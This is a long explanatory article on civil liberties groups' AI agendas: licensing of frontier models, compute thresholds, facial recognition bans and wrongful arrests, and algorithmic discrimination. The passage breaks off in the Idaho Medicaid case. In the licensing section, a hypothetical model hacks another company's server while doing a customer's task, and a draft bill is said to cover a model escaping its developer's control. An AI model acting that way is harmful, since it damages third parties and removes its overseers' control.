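# Digital rights and civil liberties groups on AI: their agendas and their objections to licensing frontier models

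## The organizations and what licensing a frontier model means

Digital rights groups are nonprofits that defend privacy, free expression and equal treatment where technology is involved. Four of the best known are the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi). They worked on policing, spying and the internet before they took up artificial intelligence, where they have focused on facial recognition, surveillance and algorithmic discrimination (worse treatment of a protected group resulting from an automated system).

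Since 2023 these groups have also faced a debate about whether the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe and how far governments should control the companies that build them. Licensing, one of the stricter proposals short of a ban, would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Some digital rights groups object to licensing, and several distrust the warnings of human extinction that often accompany it. Each group sets its own positions, so a statement by EFF doesn't represent the ACLU, and a group that has published nothing about licensing can't be assumed to oppose it.

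### The four organizations

The ACLU is the oldest of the four and by far the largest. A small group formed it in 1920 after the Palmer Raids, in which the US attorney general's agents arrested thousands of supposed radicals without warrants. Its mandate is the US Constitution, which it applies even to clients it dislikes. In 1978, ACLU lawyers defended a Nazi group's right to march through Skokie, Illinois, and the organization lost many members as a result. The ACLU's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists a staff of 2,175, including 550 attorneys, affiliates in all 50 states, and more than 110 lawsuits against the Trump administration that year. Lawsuits are its main tool, and it files some of them to obtain documents. One five-year case under the Freedom of Information Act forced the release of the secret legal memos on the torture of prisoners after 2001. A Washington office lobbies Congress,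 and a legally separate advocacy arm works on state and local bills.

EFF began with a raid on a games publisher. In 1990 the Secret Service seized the computers of Steve Jackson Games in Austin, Texas, while looking for a stolen telephone-company document, and the publisher could find no civil liberties group that understood the technology. Mitch Kapor, John Perry Barlow and John Gilmore, who knew one another from the early online world, founded EFF that July and took the case. The organization's next big case bears directly on licensing. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, that he needed an arms dealer's license to post his encryption program on the internet, and that it would refuse him one if he applied. EFF sued for him and won a ruling that software code is speech under the First Amendment, and the government changed its export rules. (The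 ruling came from the lower federal courts. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society*, otherwise a useful history, credits it to the Supreme Court, which never heard the case.)

EFF made its one serious attempt at insider politics in 1992, when it moved to Washington. It tried to soften wiretapping legislation that its supporters wanted it to fight, and left for San Francisco in debt and with half its staff gone. "We went to D.C. to play policymakers, and we got played," Kapor told *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. EFF then returned to litigation, and it filed 46 friend-of-the-court briefs in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its staff also write privacy software, lobby, and use public records laws to find out what the police have bought. In September 2025 its director described it as a 125-person organization, and more than 30,000 people donate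 to it as members. Like the ACLU, it takes no government money, as its director stressed in its *Annual Report* for 2024.

Access Now differs on that last point. It started during the Iranian election of 2009 as a team of technologists who helped people get back online while their government was blocking the internet. Emergency help is still central to its work, and its helpline for activists and journalists runs around the clock in nine languages. It also gives grants, runs RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, and coordinates a campaign against internet shutdowns. More than 130 people work for it across five continents. Access Now also does advocacy and legal interventions. Its *Combined Financial Statements* (2026) list AI as one of ten program areas and show that government grants supplied $8.3 million of its $16.8 million in revenue in 2024.

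EDRi is a network that ten privacy and civil liberties organizations from seven EU countries founded in Berlin in June 2002. EDRi's *European Digital Rights launches* (2002) explains that they founded it because more and more of the rules on interception and data retention were coming from the European Union, and the pace had picked up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. The Brussels office that speaks for them had 19 full-time employees and one part-time employee at the end of 2025, on an income of €2.47 million, 72 percent of it from foundations. Because the office is so small, EDRi depends on lobbying the EU institutions and on coalitions, while its members handle most court cases. In 2025 it joined more than 500 groups in opposing the EU's plans to cut back its digital, labor and environmental laws.

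EFF and Access Now are members of EDRi, and an EFF employee sits on its board. The ACLU is not a member. The four groups are therefore not wholly independent of one another, but EDRi's members keep their own agendas, so its view of a law should not be taken as EFF's.

### Two traditions of rights

The US Constitution mostly restrains government. The First Amendment bars officials from abridging speech, and the Fourth bars them from searching people without good reason. Neither gives anyone a claim against a private company. A lawyer trained in that tradition who reads a new AI rule will first ask what power it gives officials and how a hostile one could use it.

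European law recognizes a longer list of rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as a right in itself, alongside privacy, expression and freedom from discrimination. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state can violate people's rights by failing to protect them from private parties. On this view, regulating companies in advance is part of what a government owes its citizens. EDRi's *Who we are* names both companies and governments as powers to watch, and describes the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a good start that needs better enforcement.

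This contrast is easy to overstate. EFF says it fights corporate overreach as well as government abuse, and the ACLU relies on civil rights statutes that bind private employers and landlords. EDRi's founders were worried above all about state surveillance. Access Now, a California corporation with a Belgian sister association, argues from international human rights and fits neither category well. Still, an American free-speech lawyer sees a requirement to get a government permit before publishing something as an emergency, while people in Brussels may see it as a product safety measure.

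### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The model is a huge file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer gradually adjusts during training on text, images and code. Which models count as frontier changes as better ones appear. GPT-4, the OpenAI model legislators had in mind in 2023, was at the frontier then but is now far behind it.

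That makes for poor statutory language. A company cannot know in advance whether it is about to build "one of the most capable" models, and tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. Regulators have therefore turned to compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. The measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and for a standard design a developer can estimate it beforehand with a rule of thumb:

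operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, above a threshold of 10²⁵. Training runs of this size are expensive, so the threshold also exempts universities and small companies without naming them.

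The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for its danger, and it is becoming a less reliable one. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Developers also improve models after the main training run and let them compute for longer when they answer. A fixed computation threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. Legislators have tried to compensate by also considering company size. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 imposes its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, ArcaMax reported.

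### From disclosure to a license

"Regulating frontier AI" can mean anything from requiring developers to publish a document to making them wait for a permit. An imaginary developer, Dunmore, plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and release it on June 1. Its own tests later show that the model is good at breaking into computer networks.

Under a disclosure rule, Dunmore publishes a safety framework (which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds one) and a summary of its results, then releases the model on June 1. No official has to approve anything, but outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised. How useful that is depends on how well the rule is carried out. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will matter for AI governance well outside the state.

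Incident reporting starts when something goes wrong. In July the model, while doing a task for a customer, breaks into another company's server and causes serious damage. Dunmore has to tell a government office within a deadline. In California, this is normally 15 days for incidents classed as critical under the law. Officials learn something they can use for the next model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

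In an independent audit, outside experts evaluate Dunmore's model instead of leaving that to the company. They get access to the model and the company's records, rerun the tests, and may find that the safeguards fail when a user rephrases a request. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, includes audits of this kind and scales its duties to the developer's size. Who should do the auditing is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, points out that a private auditing industry would have to start from nothing, while government assessors could be faster and more independent as long as there are only about five frontier developers.

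Under a liability rule, Dunmore doesn't have to do anything on June 1. If the model later wipes a hospital's records, the hospital sues, and a court decides whether Dunmore has to pay. This could be a heavier burden than an audit because it could bankrupt the company, or a lighter one because no official ever rules on the model in advance. Much depends on whether the legislature grants a safe harbor, meaning immunity for developers that took certain steps. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, is the part that would give the other duties consequences, but also the hardest to turn into a workable standard.

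Under a power to block, Dunmore may still release its model on June 1 unless the government stops it, and how easily the government can do that varies a great deal. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill, circulated that month by the AI company Anthropic, that sets a high threshold. Outside evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to block the model. This would require a foreseeable, imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the evidence against Dunmore's model pointed to a cyberattack that would cause $200 million in damage and injure nobody, the court could not block it.

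Licensing reverses the default, so Dunmore cannot release a model until the agency approves its application, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. The agency can attach conditions to the license and can later revoke it. If the rule also covers training, Dunmore needs permission before the model exists, based on its plans and its compute estimate. If the agency has too few experts, models wait in a queue under licensing, whereas an agency with only the power to block releases will let them through unexamined.

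There is a good argument for licensing despite that drawback. Suppose Dunmore plans to release open weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. A court order on June 10 would come too late, because copies would already be on thousands of machines. Any effective control on such a model has to apply before release, and a license is the surest way to guarantee that someone examines the model by then.

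These forms are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. Dunmore might face a nominally voluntary review by a government that is also its customer and can make trouble for it in other ways. If Dunmore cannot realistically refuse, the review is de facto licensing, but with no statute defining what the reviewers may ask for or when they must answer.

### Where the licensing proposal came from

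The best-known early call for licensing came from the industry. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Federal interest in licensing then faded. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing at that time with a later federal government that worried about overregulation and fought the states' attempts to regulate, while what agreement there was centered on published safety frameworks. Officials who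 had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI changed their tone after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, although Lau and colleagues report that the White House was still holding to a voluntary program that month. Many bills have been introduced but few enacted, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes, and as of December 2026 no federal statute requires an American developer to hold a license to train or release a frontier model.

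## Facial recognition and police surveillance

The four organizations take their strongest position on AI in the case of facial recognition, where all of them have called for bans on at least some uses. The software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint, and compares it with faceprints made from other pictures. It gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold the operator sets. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator is looking for.

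Detectives mostly use facial recognition software to search a database of mugshots or driver's license photos for the faces most like one in a security camera still. Live facial recognition checks everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist, so it scans people nobody suspects of anything.

### How the ACLU took up the issue

The ACLU came to facial recognition through its older work on privacy, but its main complaint at first was that the technology didn't work. In June 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, started running face recognition on people walking through the Ybor City district. The ACLU of Florida requested the system's logs that August. According to the ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* (2002), the software had never identified anyone in the police database, and some of its false matches paired men with women. The police had already stopped using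 the system, and said this was because of a redistricting.

By 2018 facial recognition worked much better, and Amazon was selling it to the police under the name Rekognition. ACLU affiliates in California, Oregon and Florida filed records requests and learned that the city of Orlando and the sheriff of Washington County, Oregon, had been customers since 2017. The sheriff's office had loaded at least 300,000 mugshots and built an app so that deputies could search them from the street. Amazon had promised Orlando free consulting. The ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* recounts that Amazon also had the sheriff's office sign a nondisclosure agreement, which the county later cited when it withheld documents. A county employee had warned in an email that the "ACLU might consider this the government getting in bed with big data." The ACLU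 asked both places for any record of a public discussion beforehand, or of rules protecting people's rights, and neither produced one.

More than two dozen organizations, including EFF, signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the service to governments. According to WHYY, a Philadelphia public broadcaster, Orlando replied that pilot programs are meant to address such concerns while the technology is being tested. Within a month the coalition had grown to nearly 70 groups, and some Amazon employees and shareholders had joined in.

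### The Rekognition test

In July 2018 the ACLU of Northern California spent $12.33 to test Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. It loaded 25,000 public arrest photos and searched them with a photo of every member of Congress, leaving the match threshold at Amazon's default of 80 percent. The software matched 28 of the 535 members with somebody else's mugshot, including John Lewis, the civil rights leader. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that people of color made up nearly 40 percent of the false matches but 20 percent of Congress.

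Amazon objected to the 80 percent confidence threshold in the ACLU's test. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, its head of machine learning, Wood (2018), defended 80 percent for general uses but recommended 99 percent for law enforcement. Amazon also ran its own version of the test against a larger database and reported no false matches at 99 percent. The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had given the figure as 95 percent only the day before, and that a 2017 blog post Amazon wrote with Washington County, to teach people how to search arrest photos, had set the threshold at 85 percent.

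The ACLU tested Rekognition with its default settings, and nothing required police departments to change them. Amazon was right that the test is weak evidence of how the software performs at a 99 percent confidence threshold. But if a vendor knows that the default is unsafe for police use and sells the product to police anyway, it has a problem however well the software performs at its best settings.

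The racial disparity is harder to interpret. By the ACLU's percentages, the software falsely matched about 10 percent of the members of color and 4 percent of the others. The gap is large, but it rests on about 11 people. Black Americans are also overrepresented among people arrested, so Black members of Congress probably had more lookalikes in the database, and even software that was equally accurate for all races would have falsely matched them more often. The test couldn't separate this effect from bias in the software.

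Searches of large databases can misidentify many people even when false matches are rare, because the software compares each person with everyone in the database. The test compared each of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 strangers, which made about 13.4 million comparisons and produced 28 false matches. That is roughly one false match in 480,000 comparisons, but it still meant that about one member in 19 was wrongly identified as someone with an arrest record.

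### Error rates in 2018 and now

Better evidence on bias had come out that February. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

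Those numbers measure errors in guessing someone's sex, though advocates often cite them as error rates for police facial recognition. Deciding whether two photos show the same person is a different task, as Amazon pointed out when a follow-up study in January 2019 found similar problems in Rekognition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* reproduces the company's reply. The numbers are also from 2018, and the companies improved their products soon afterward.

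Face matching turned out to have the same problem, which weakened Amazon's objection. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. The rates were generally higher for African and East Asian faces than for eastern European ones, and higher for women than for men, though some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

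Overall accuracy has improved greatly. NIST found that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. In its continuing tests, the best algorithms now miss roughly one person in a thousand when searching millions of good mugshots, at a threshold where 0.3 percent of searches for someone who isn't in the database return a false match. Those figures are for cooperative subjects in decent lighting. A ceiling camera's image of a shoplifter is much harder to match, and NIST doesn't control which algorithm a police department buys or which photo a detective submits.

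### A crowd of 50,000

Live facial recognition has a further difficulty, even if the software is good. Suppose 50,000 people walk into a stadium, five of them are on a police watchlist, and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

false alerts = (50,000 − 5) × 0.001 ≈ 50

Even if the system catches all five wanted people in the stadium, the police get about 55 alerts, and only 9 percent of them are right. Officers who act on every alert would stop about 50 innocent people. The software is "99.9 percent accurate" about the innocent, but most of its alerts are false because nearly everyone in the stadium is innocent.

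The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and a tuned system can do better. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's system in 2023 and measured about one false alert per 6,000 passersby with a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, the stadium would produce about eight false alerts. Whether eight is tolerable depends on how officers respond. The harm is small if an officer compares the two photos and lets the person walk on, but serious if the officer draws a gun.

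Unequal error rates make false alerts fall disproportionately on some groups. If a system scans a crowd of 50,000 with an average false alert rate of 0.1 percent, it produces 50 false alerts. If the rate for one group, a tenth of the crowd, is ten times the rate for everyone else, those 5,000 people receive about 26 of the 50 false alerts, more than the other 45,000 combined.

### Making the police ask permission

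The ACLU had meanwhile been working on who decides whether the police get such tools. Its California affiliates wrote a model ordinance in 2014, and Santa Clara County passed the first law of this type in 2016, according to EFF, which campaigned for it. The principles in the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* require a police department to get the city council's approval, after a public process, before it acquires or uses any surveillance technology. Each approval covers a specific technology and specific uses, and the department must report on them every year. The campaign's 17 national partners ranged from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to shrink the federal government. After Dayton and Detroit adopted such laws, Marlow, the ACLU lawyer who ran the campaign, counted 21 of them, covering more than 17 million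 residents.

The ACLU and EFF built a rule that requires police to get permission in advance from elected representatives. This is effectively a licensing system, so the two groups don't object to advance permission in general. A license to release a frontier model, however, would give a government agency power over a private developer. Someone who worries mainly about state power can consistently support the police rule and oppose the frontier model license.

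In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its departments from using facial recognition, when its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 for the ordinance. The ACLU of Northern California and EFF both belonged to the coalition behind it, which argued that face surveillance is "incompatible with a healthy democracy," in the words of the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's change of policy to the false arrest of Denise Green, a Black driver. Her case involved a license plate reader, which had flagged her car by mistake, rather than facial recognition.

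Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against San Francisco's facial recognition ban, citing public safety. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the technology makes it cheaper and faster to find suspects and missing people, and that comparisons with China ignored America's constitutional protections, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. The ban never applied to shops or federal agents. Within months, the supervisors amended it to let city departments own phones and other devices with built-in facial recognition, as long as nobody uses the feature. In 2024 the city's voters allowed the police to try other surveillance tools for a year before asking for approval, but left the facial recognition ban in place.

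Some police departments decided that a ban on using facial recognition software still let them receive results from an agency that had it. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that Marlow disputed this reading for Northampton, Massachusetts, where the law forbids spending even staff time on facial recognition. A city can do little to stop a neighboring sheriff from using a facial recognition database, which is one reason campaigners wanted a federal ban.

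### Robert Williams and Clearview AI

In January 2020, Detroit police made the first publicly known wrongful arrest based on a facial recognition match. They handcuffed Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours over watches stolen from a store in 2018. They had sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned Williams's expired driver's license photo. Detroit police then put that photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams, and a detective got a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak the evidence was, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

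The lineup adds very little evidence beyond the match, because the software has already found a person who resembles the thief and a witness will naturally choose that person. The ACLU sued in 2021, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 (White 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Under the settlement, the police may no longer arrest anyone on a match alone or on a match followed directly by a lineup, and they need independent evidence before they hold a lineup. The city must also audit its cases back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years (ACLU, *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*).

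Detroit's police department said it had already fixed the problem. It told Michigan Public, for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that it had adopted a dedicated policy with three independent sign-offs after the Williams arrest. Neither that policy nor the surveillance oversight law the city passed in 2021 prevented a third known wrongful arrest, in 2023, of a woman who was eight months pregnant.

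The ACLU's case against Clearview AI challenged the creation of the company's database. Clearview had copied billions of photos from the internet, made a faceprint from each, and sold searches to the police and, for a time, to private companies. The ACLU sued in May 2020 under an Illinois law that forbids companies to take someone's faceprint without written consent. Clearview said that the First Amendment protected its work. The ACLU, though known for defending free speech, replied that capturing a faceprint is conduct, not speech. EFF filed a brief supporting the ACLU's side but accepted that faceprinting has some First Amendment protection, arguing that the privacy law was justified anyway. This disagreement about what counts as speech could be important for a rule on publishing AI models.

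The case ended in a settlement in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most businesses and private individuals access to its database, and a five-year ban, expiring in 2027, on selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police. ACLU lawyers and Clearview both presented this as a victory. Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU* reports that the company called it "a huge win." Clearview kept its main market, police departments outside Illinois. Adam Schwartz of EFF concluded that privacy laws must also ban government use, in a statement to Security Management for *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*.

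### The campaign for a ban in Europe

Access Now and EDRi asked for more than the American groups had won in any city. In June 2021 Access Now, with EDRi, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others, published an open letter calling for a global ban on facial recognition and similar technologies wherever they enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. More than 170 organizations signed the letter, which called for the ban to cover companies as well as governments. They held that no technical or legal safeguard could make such surveillance acceptable, a position that rules out the kind of compromise Detroit later accepted.

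EDRi had started its own campaign, Reclaim Your Face, in late 2020 and soon turned it into a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign. Only about 80,000 had signed when collection closed in August 2022. The idea had much more support inside the EU's institutions. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on recognizing people in public spaces in June 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put a full ban on live identification into the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. National governments, which run the police, secured exceptions to the ban.

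Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass a law to allow these uses, and each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

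The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or security camera footage, which is essentially what Clearview does. Its limits on searching recorded footage are much weaker. The Act classifies these searches as high-risk but does not ban them, and when those rules take effect, police will generally need authorization within 48 hours. They will not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from facts tied to the crime, so a search like the one that led Detroit police to Robert Williams would be exempt. However, the Act forbids police to make a decision against someone based solely on the result. The Act does not cover national security agencies.

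When the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. That criticism is fair if the Act is judged against the open letter, but Europeans got quite a lot compared with the United States, where no federal statute restricts police use of facial recognition.

### Bans, use and wrongful arrests by late 2026

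The American campaign to ban police use of facial recognition peaked early. About 18 cities had passed bans by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Crime then rose, and some governments repealed or loosened their bans. New Orleans recorded 67 percent more homicides over two years than over the previous two. Its police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, urged the city council to repeal its ban, telling reporters that "technology is needed to solve these crimes," as Carrier Management (2022) reported. The council repealed it in July 2022. Virginia dropped its prohibition on local police use the same month, a year after approving it. Vermont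 kept its near-total ban but exempted investigations of child sexual exploitation, according to SDM, a security industry magazine. Anchorage, by contrast, passed a near-total ban on government use in 2023.

The strongest argument for the technology is its use in child exploitation cases, which the exemption covers. Amazon has cited trafficking victims and missing children since 2018, in a statement that Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software* printed in full. An investigator with a photo of an unknown abused child may have no other lead, and a wrong match does limited damage if a human checks it carefully. A total ban would stop police from using the technology even in these cases. It is much harder to say how many ordinary crimes the technology solves, because few police departments publish how many searches they run and what came of them.

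Legislators have mostly settled on restrictions short of a ban. By the end of 2024, fifteen states had laws limiting police use of facial recognition (Laperruque, 2025, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*). Use of the technology has spread despite such restrictions. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had been getting live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although a city ordinance allowed only searches for suspects in specific violent crimes. In June 404 Media reported that US immigration agents were identifying people in the street by pointing a phone at them.

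Wrongful arrests have also continued. In June 2026 the ACLU sued over the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 known cases like his. Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the restaurant's video screen with a cell phone, and the sheriff's office apparently searched with that photo and reported a "93% match" to Dillon. That number is a similarity score, not the probability that the man was Dillon, but the warrant application presented it as conclusive.

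The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the detective had several reasons to doubt that Dillon was the suspect. The restaurant's manager said that the suspect was a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county. Dillon told the detective by phone about a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that the detective told the judge none of this and never showed the child a photo. The manager, who had been busy and missed most of the encounter, picked Dillon from a lineup. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

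Two more cases made the news that September. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) described a woman's suit over the six months she spent in jail after a false match by police in North Dakota. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reported that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had taken up the case of a man whom Reno police arrested after a casino's system matched his face.

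The fifteen known wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many facial recognition searches American police run. Fifteen is also a minimum, since suspects often never learn that facial recognition software identified them, and those who plead guilty to get out of jail don't sue.

The groups and the industry draw different conclusions from these cases. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police who treat a list of candidates as grounds for arrest when it is only a lead to investigate. The Dillon and Williams cases fit that explanation well, and the Detroit settlement addresses that failure. EFF does not think better procedure is enough. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, wrote that face recognition is too dangerous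 in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not" because it is so invasive. A better algorithm and a corroboration rule would do much to prevent wrongful arrests, but a better algorithm would also make it easier for a government to find out who attended a protest. The ACLU makes both arguments, calling for bans in legislatures and accepting limits in settlements.

Courts have begun to impose the corroboration rule themselves. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for check fraud at a bank where he had not been. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and found that the detective could not claim immunity at that stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). This is an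 early ruling by one trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. It also leaves police free to scan anyone, as long as they find other evidence before making an arrest.

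## Discrimination by automated decisions

Face recognition software makes more mistakes about Black women, though nobody programs it to. Similar unequal errors occur in software that ranks job applicants, chooses who sees an advertisement or sets a disabled person's benefits. The ACLU took up this problem early, in a 2012 case about a formula simple enough to run in a spreadsheet.

### How software discriminates without being told to

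Most decision software learns from past cases. Developers supply records about people and the outcome to be predicted, and an algorithm finds the combination of details that best predicts it. Skewed records therefore produce skewed predictions. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for rating résumés. The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's." Records can also leave people out. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested products from five large companies and found that the products got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

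An algorithm can discriminate by race or sex even after both are deleted from the records, because other details, called proxy variables, correlate with them. In a segregated city, a zip code is a fairly good predictor of race, and a long gap in a work history is a weaker predictor of sex. An algorithm can combine dozens of weak proxies into a strong one without its developers noticing. Deletion also makes bias harder to detect, since nobody can compare how two groups fared without knowing who belongs to which.

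A badly chosen prediction target is even harder to spot. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), studied software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted the sickest patients, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The study estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Testing how accurately the software predicted costs would not have revealed the disparity, because it was about equally accurate for both races.

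### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law calls deliberate discrimination disparate treatment. Disparate impact is unjustified harm that a neutral-looking practice does disproportionately to a protected group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971, in a case about a power company that required high school diplomas for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main statute on job discrimination, in 1991. It is the natural legal theory for challenging decisions made by software, because an applicant will rarely find anyone who meant to discriminate.

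The usual first test for discrimination comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the employment law firm NT Lakis. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take an automated test, and 60 from the first group pass but only 40 from the second.

ratio = (40/100) ÷ (60/100) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.8. The employer can still win by showing that the test is job-related and a business necessity, unless the applicants point to an equally good test with a smaller gap that the employer refused to use.

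The rule is crude because it ignores the size of the groups. If 6 of 10 people pass from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio is again 0.67, but chance alone would often produce a gap of two people. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, chance would produce a gap that large only about five times in a thousand. With 10,000 in each group, pass rates of 60 and 50 percent satisfy the rule with a ratio of 0.83, although 1,000 fewer people passed from one group. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

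### The Idaho Medicaid formula

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise be entitled to institutional care. In 2011 the state cut many of their budgets and sent notices that didn't explain why. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which brought the case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state called its formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it when the participants' lawyers asked how the amounts had been calculated.

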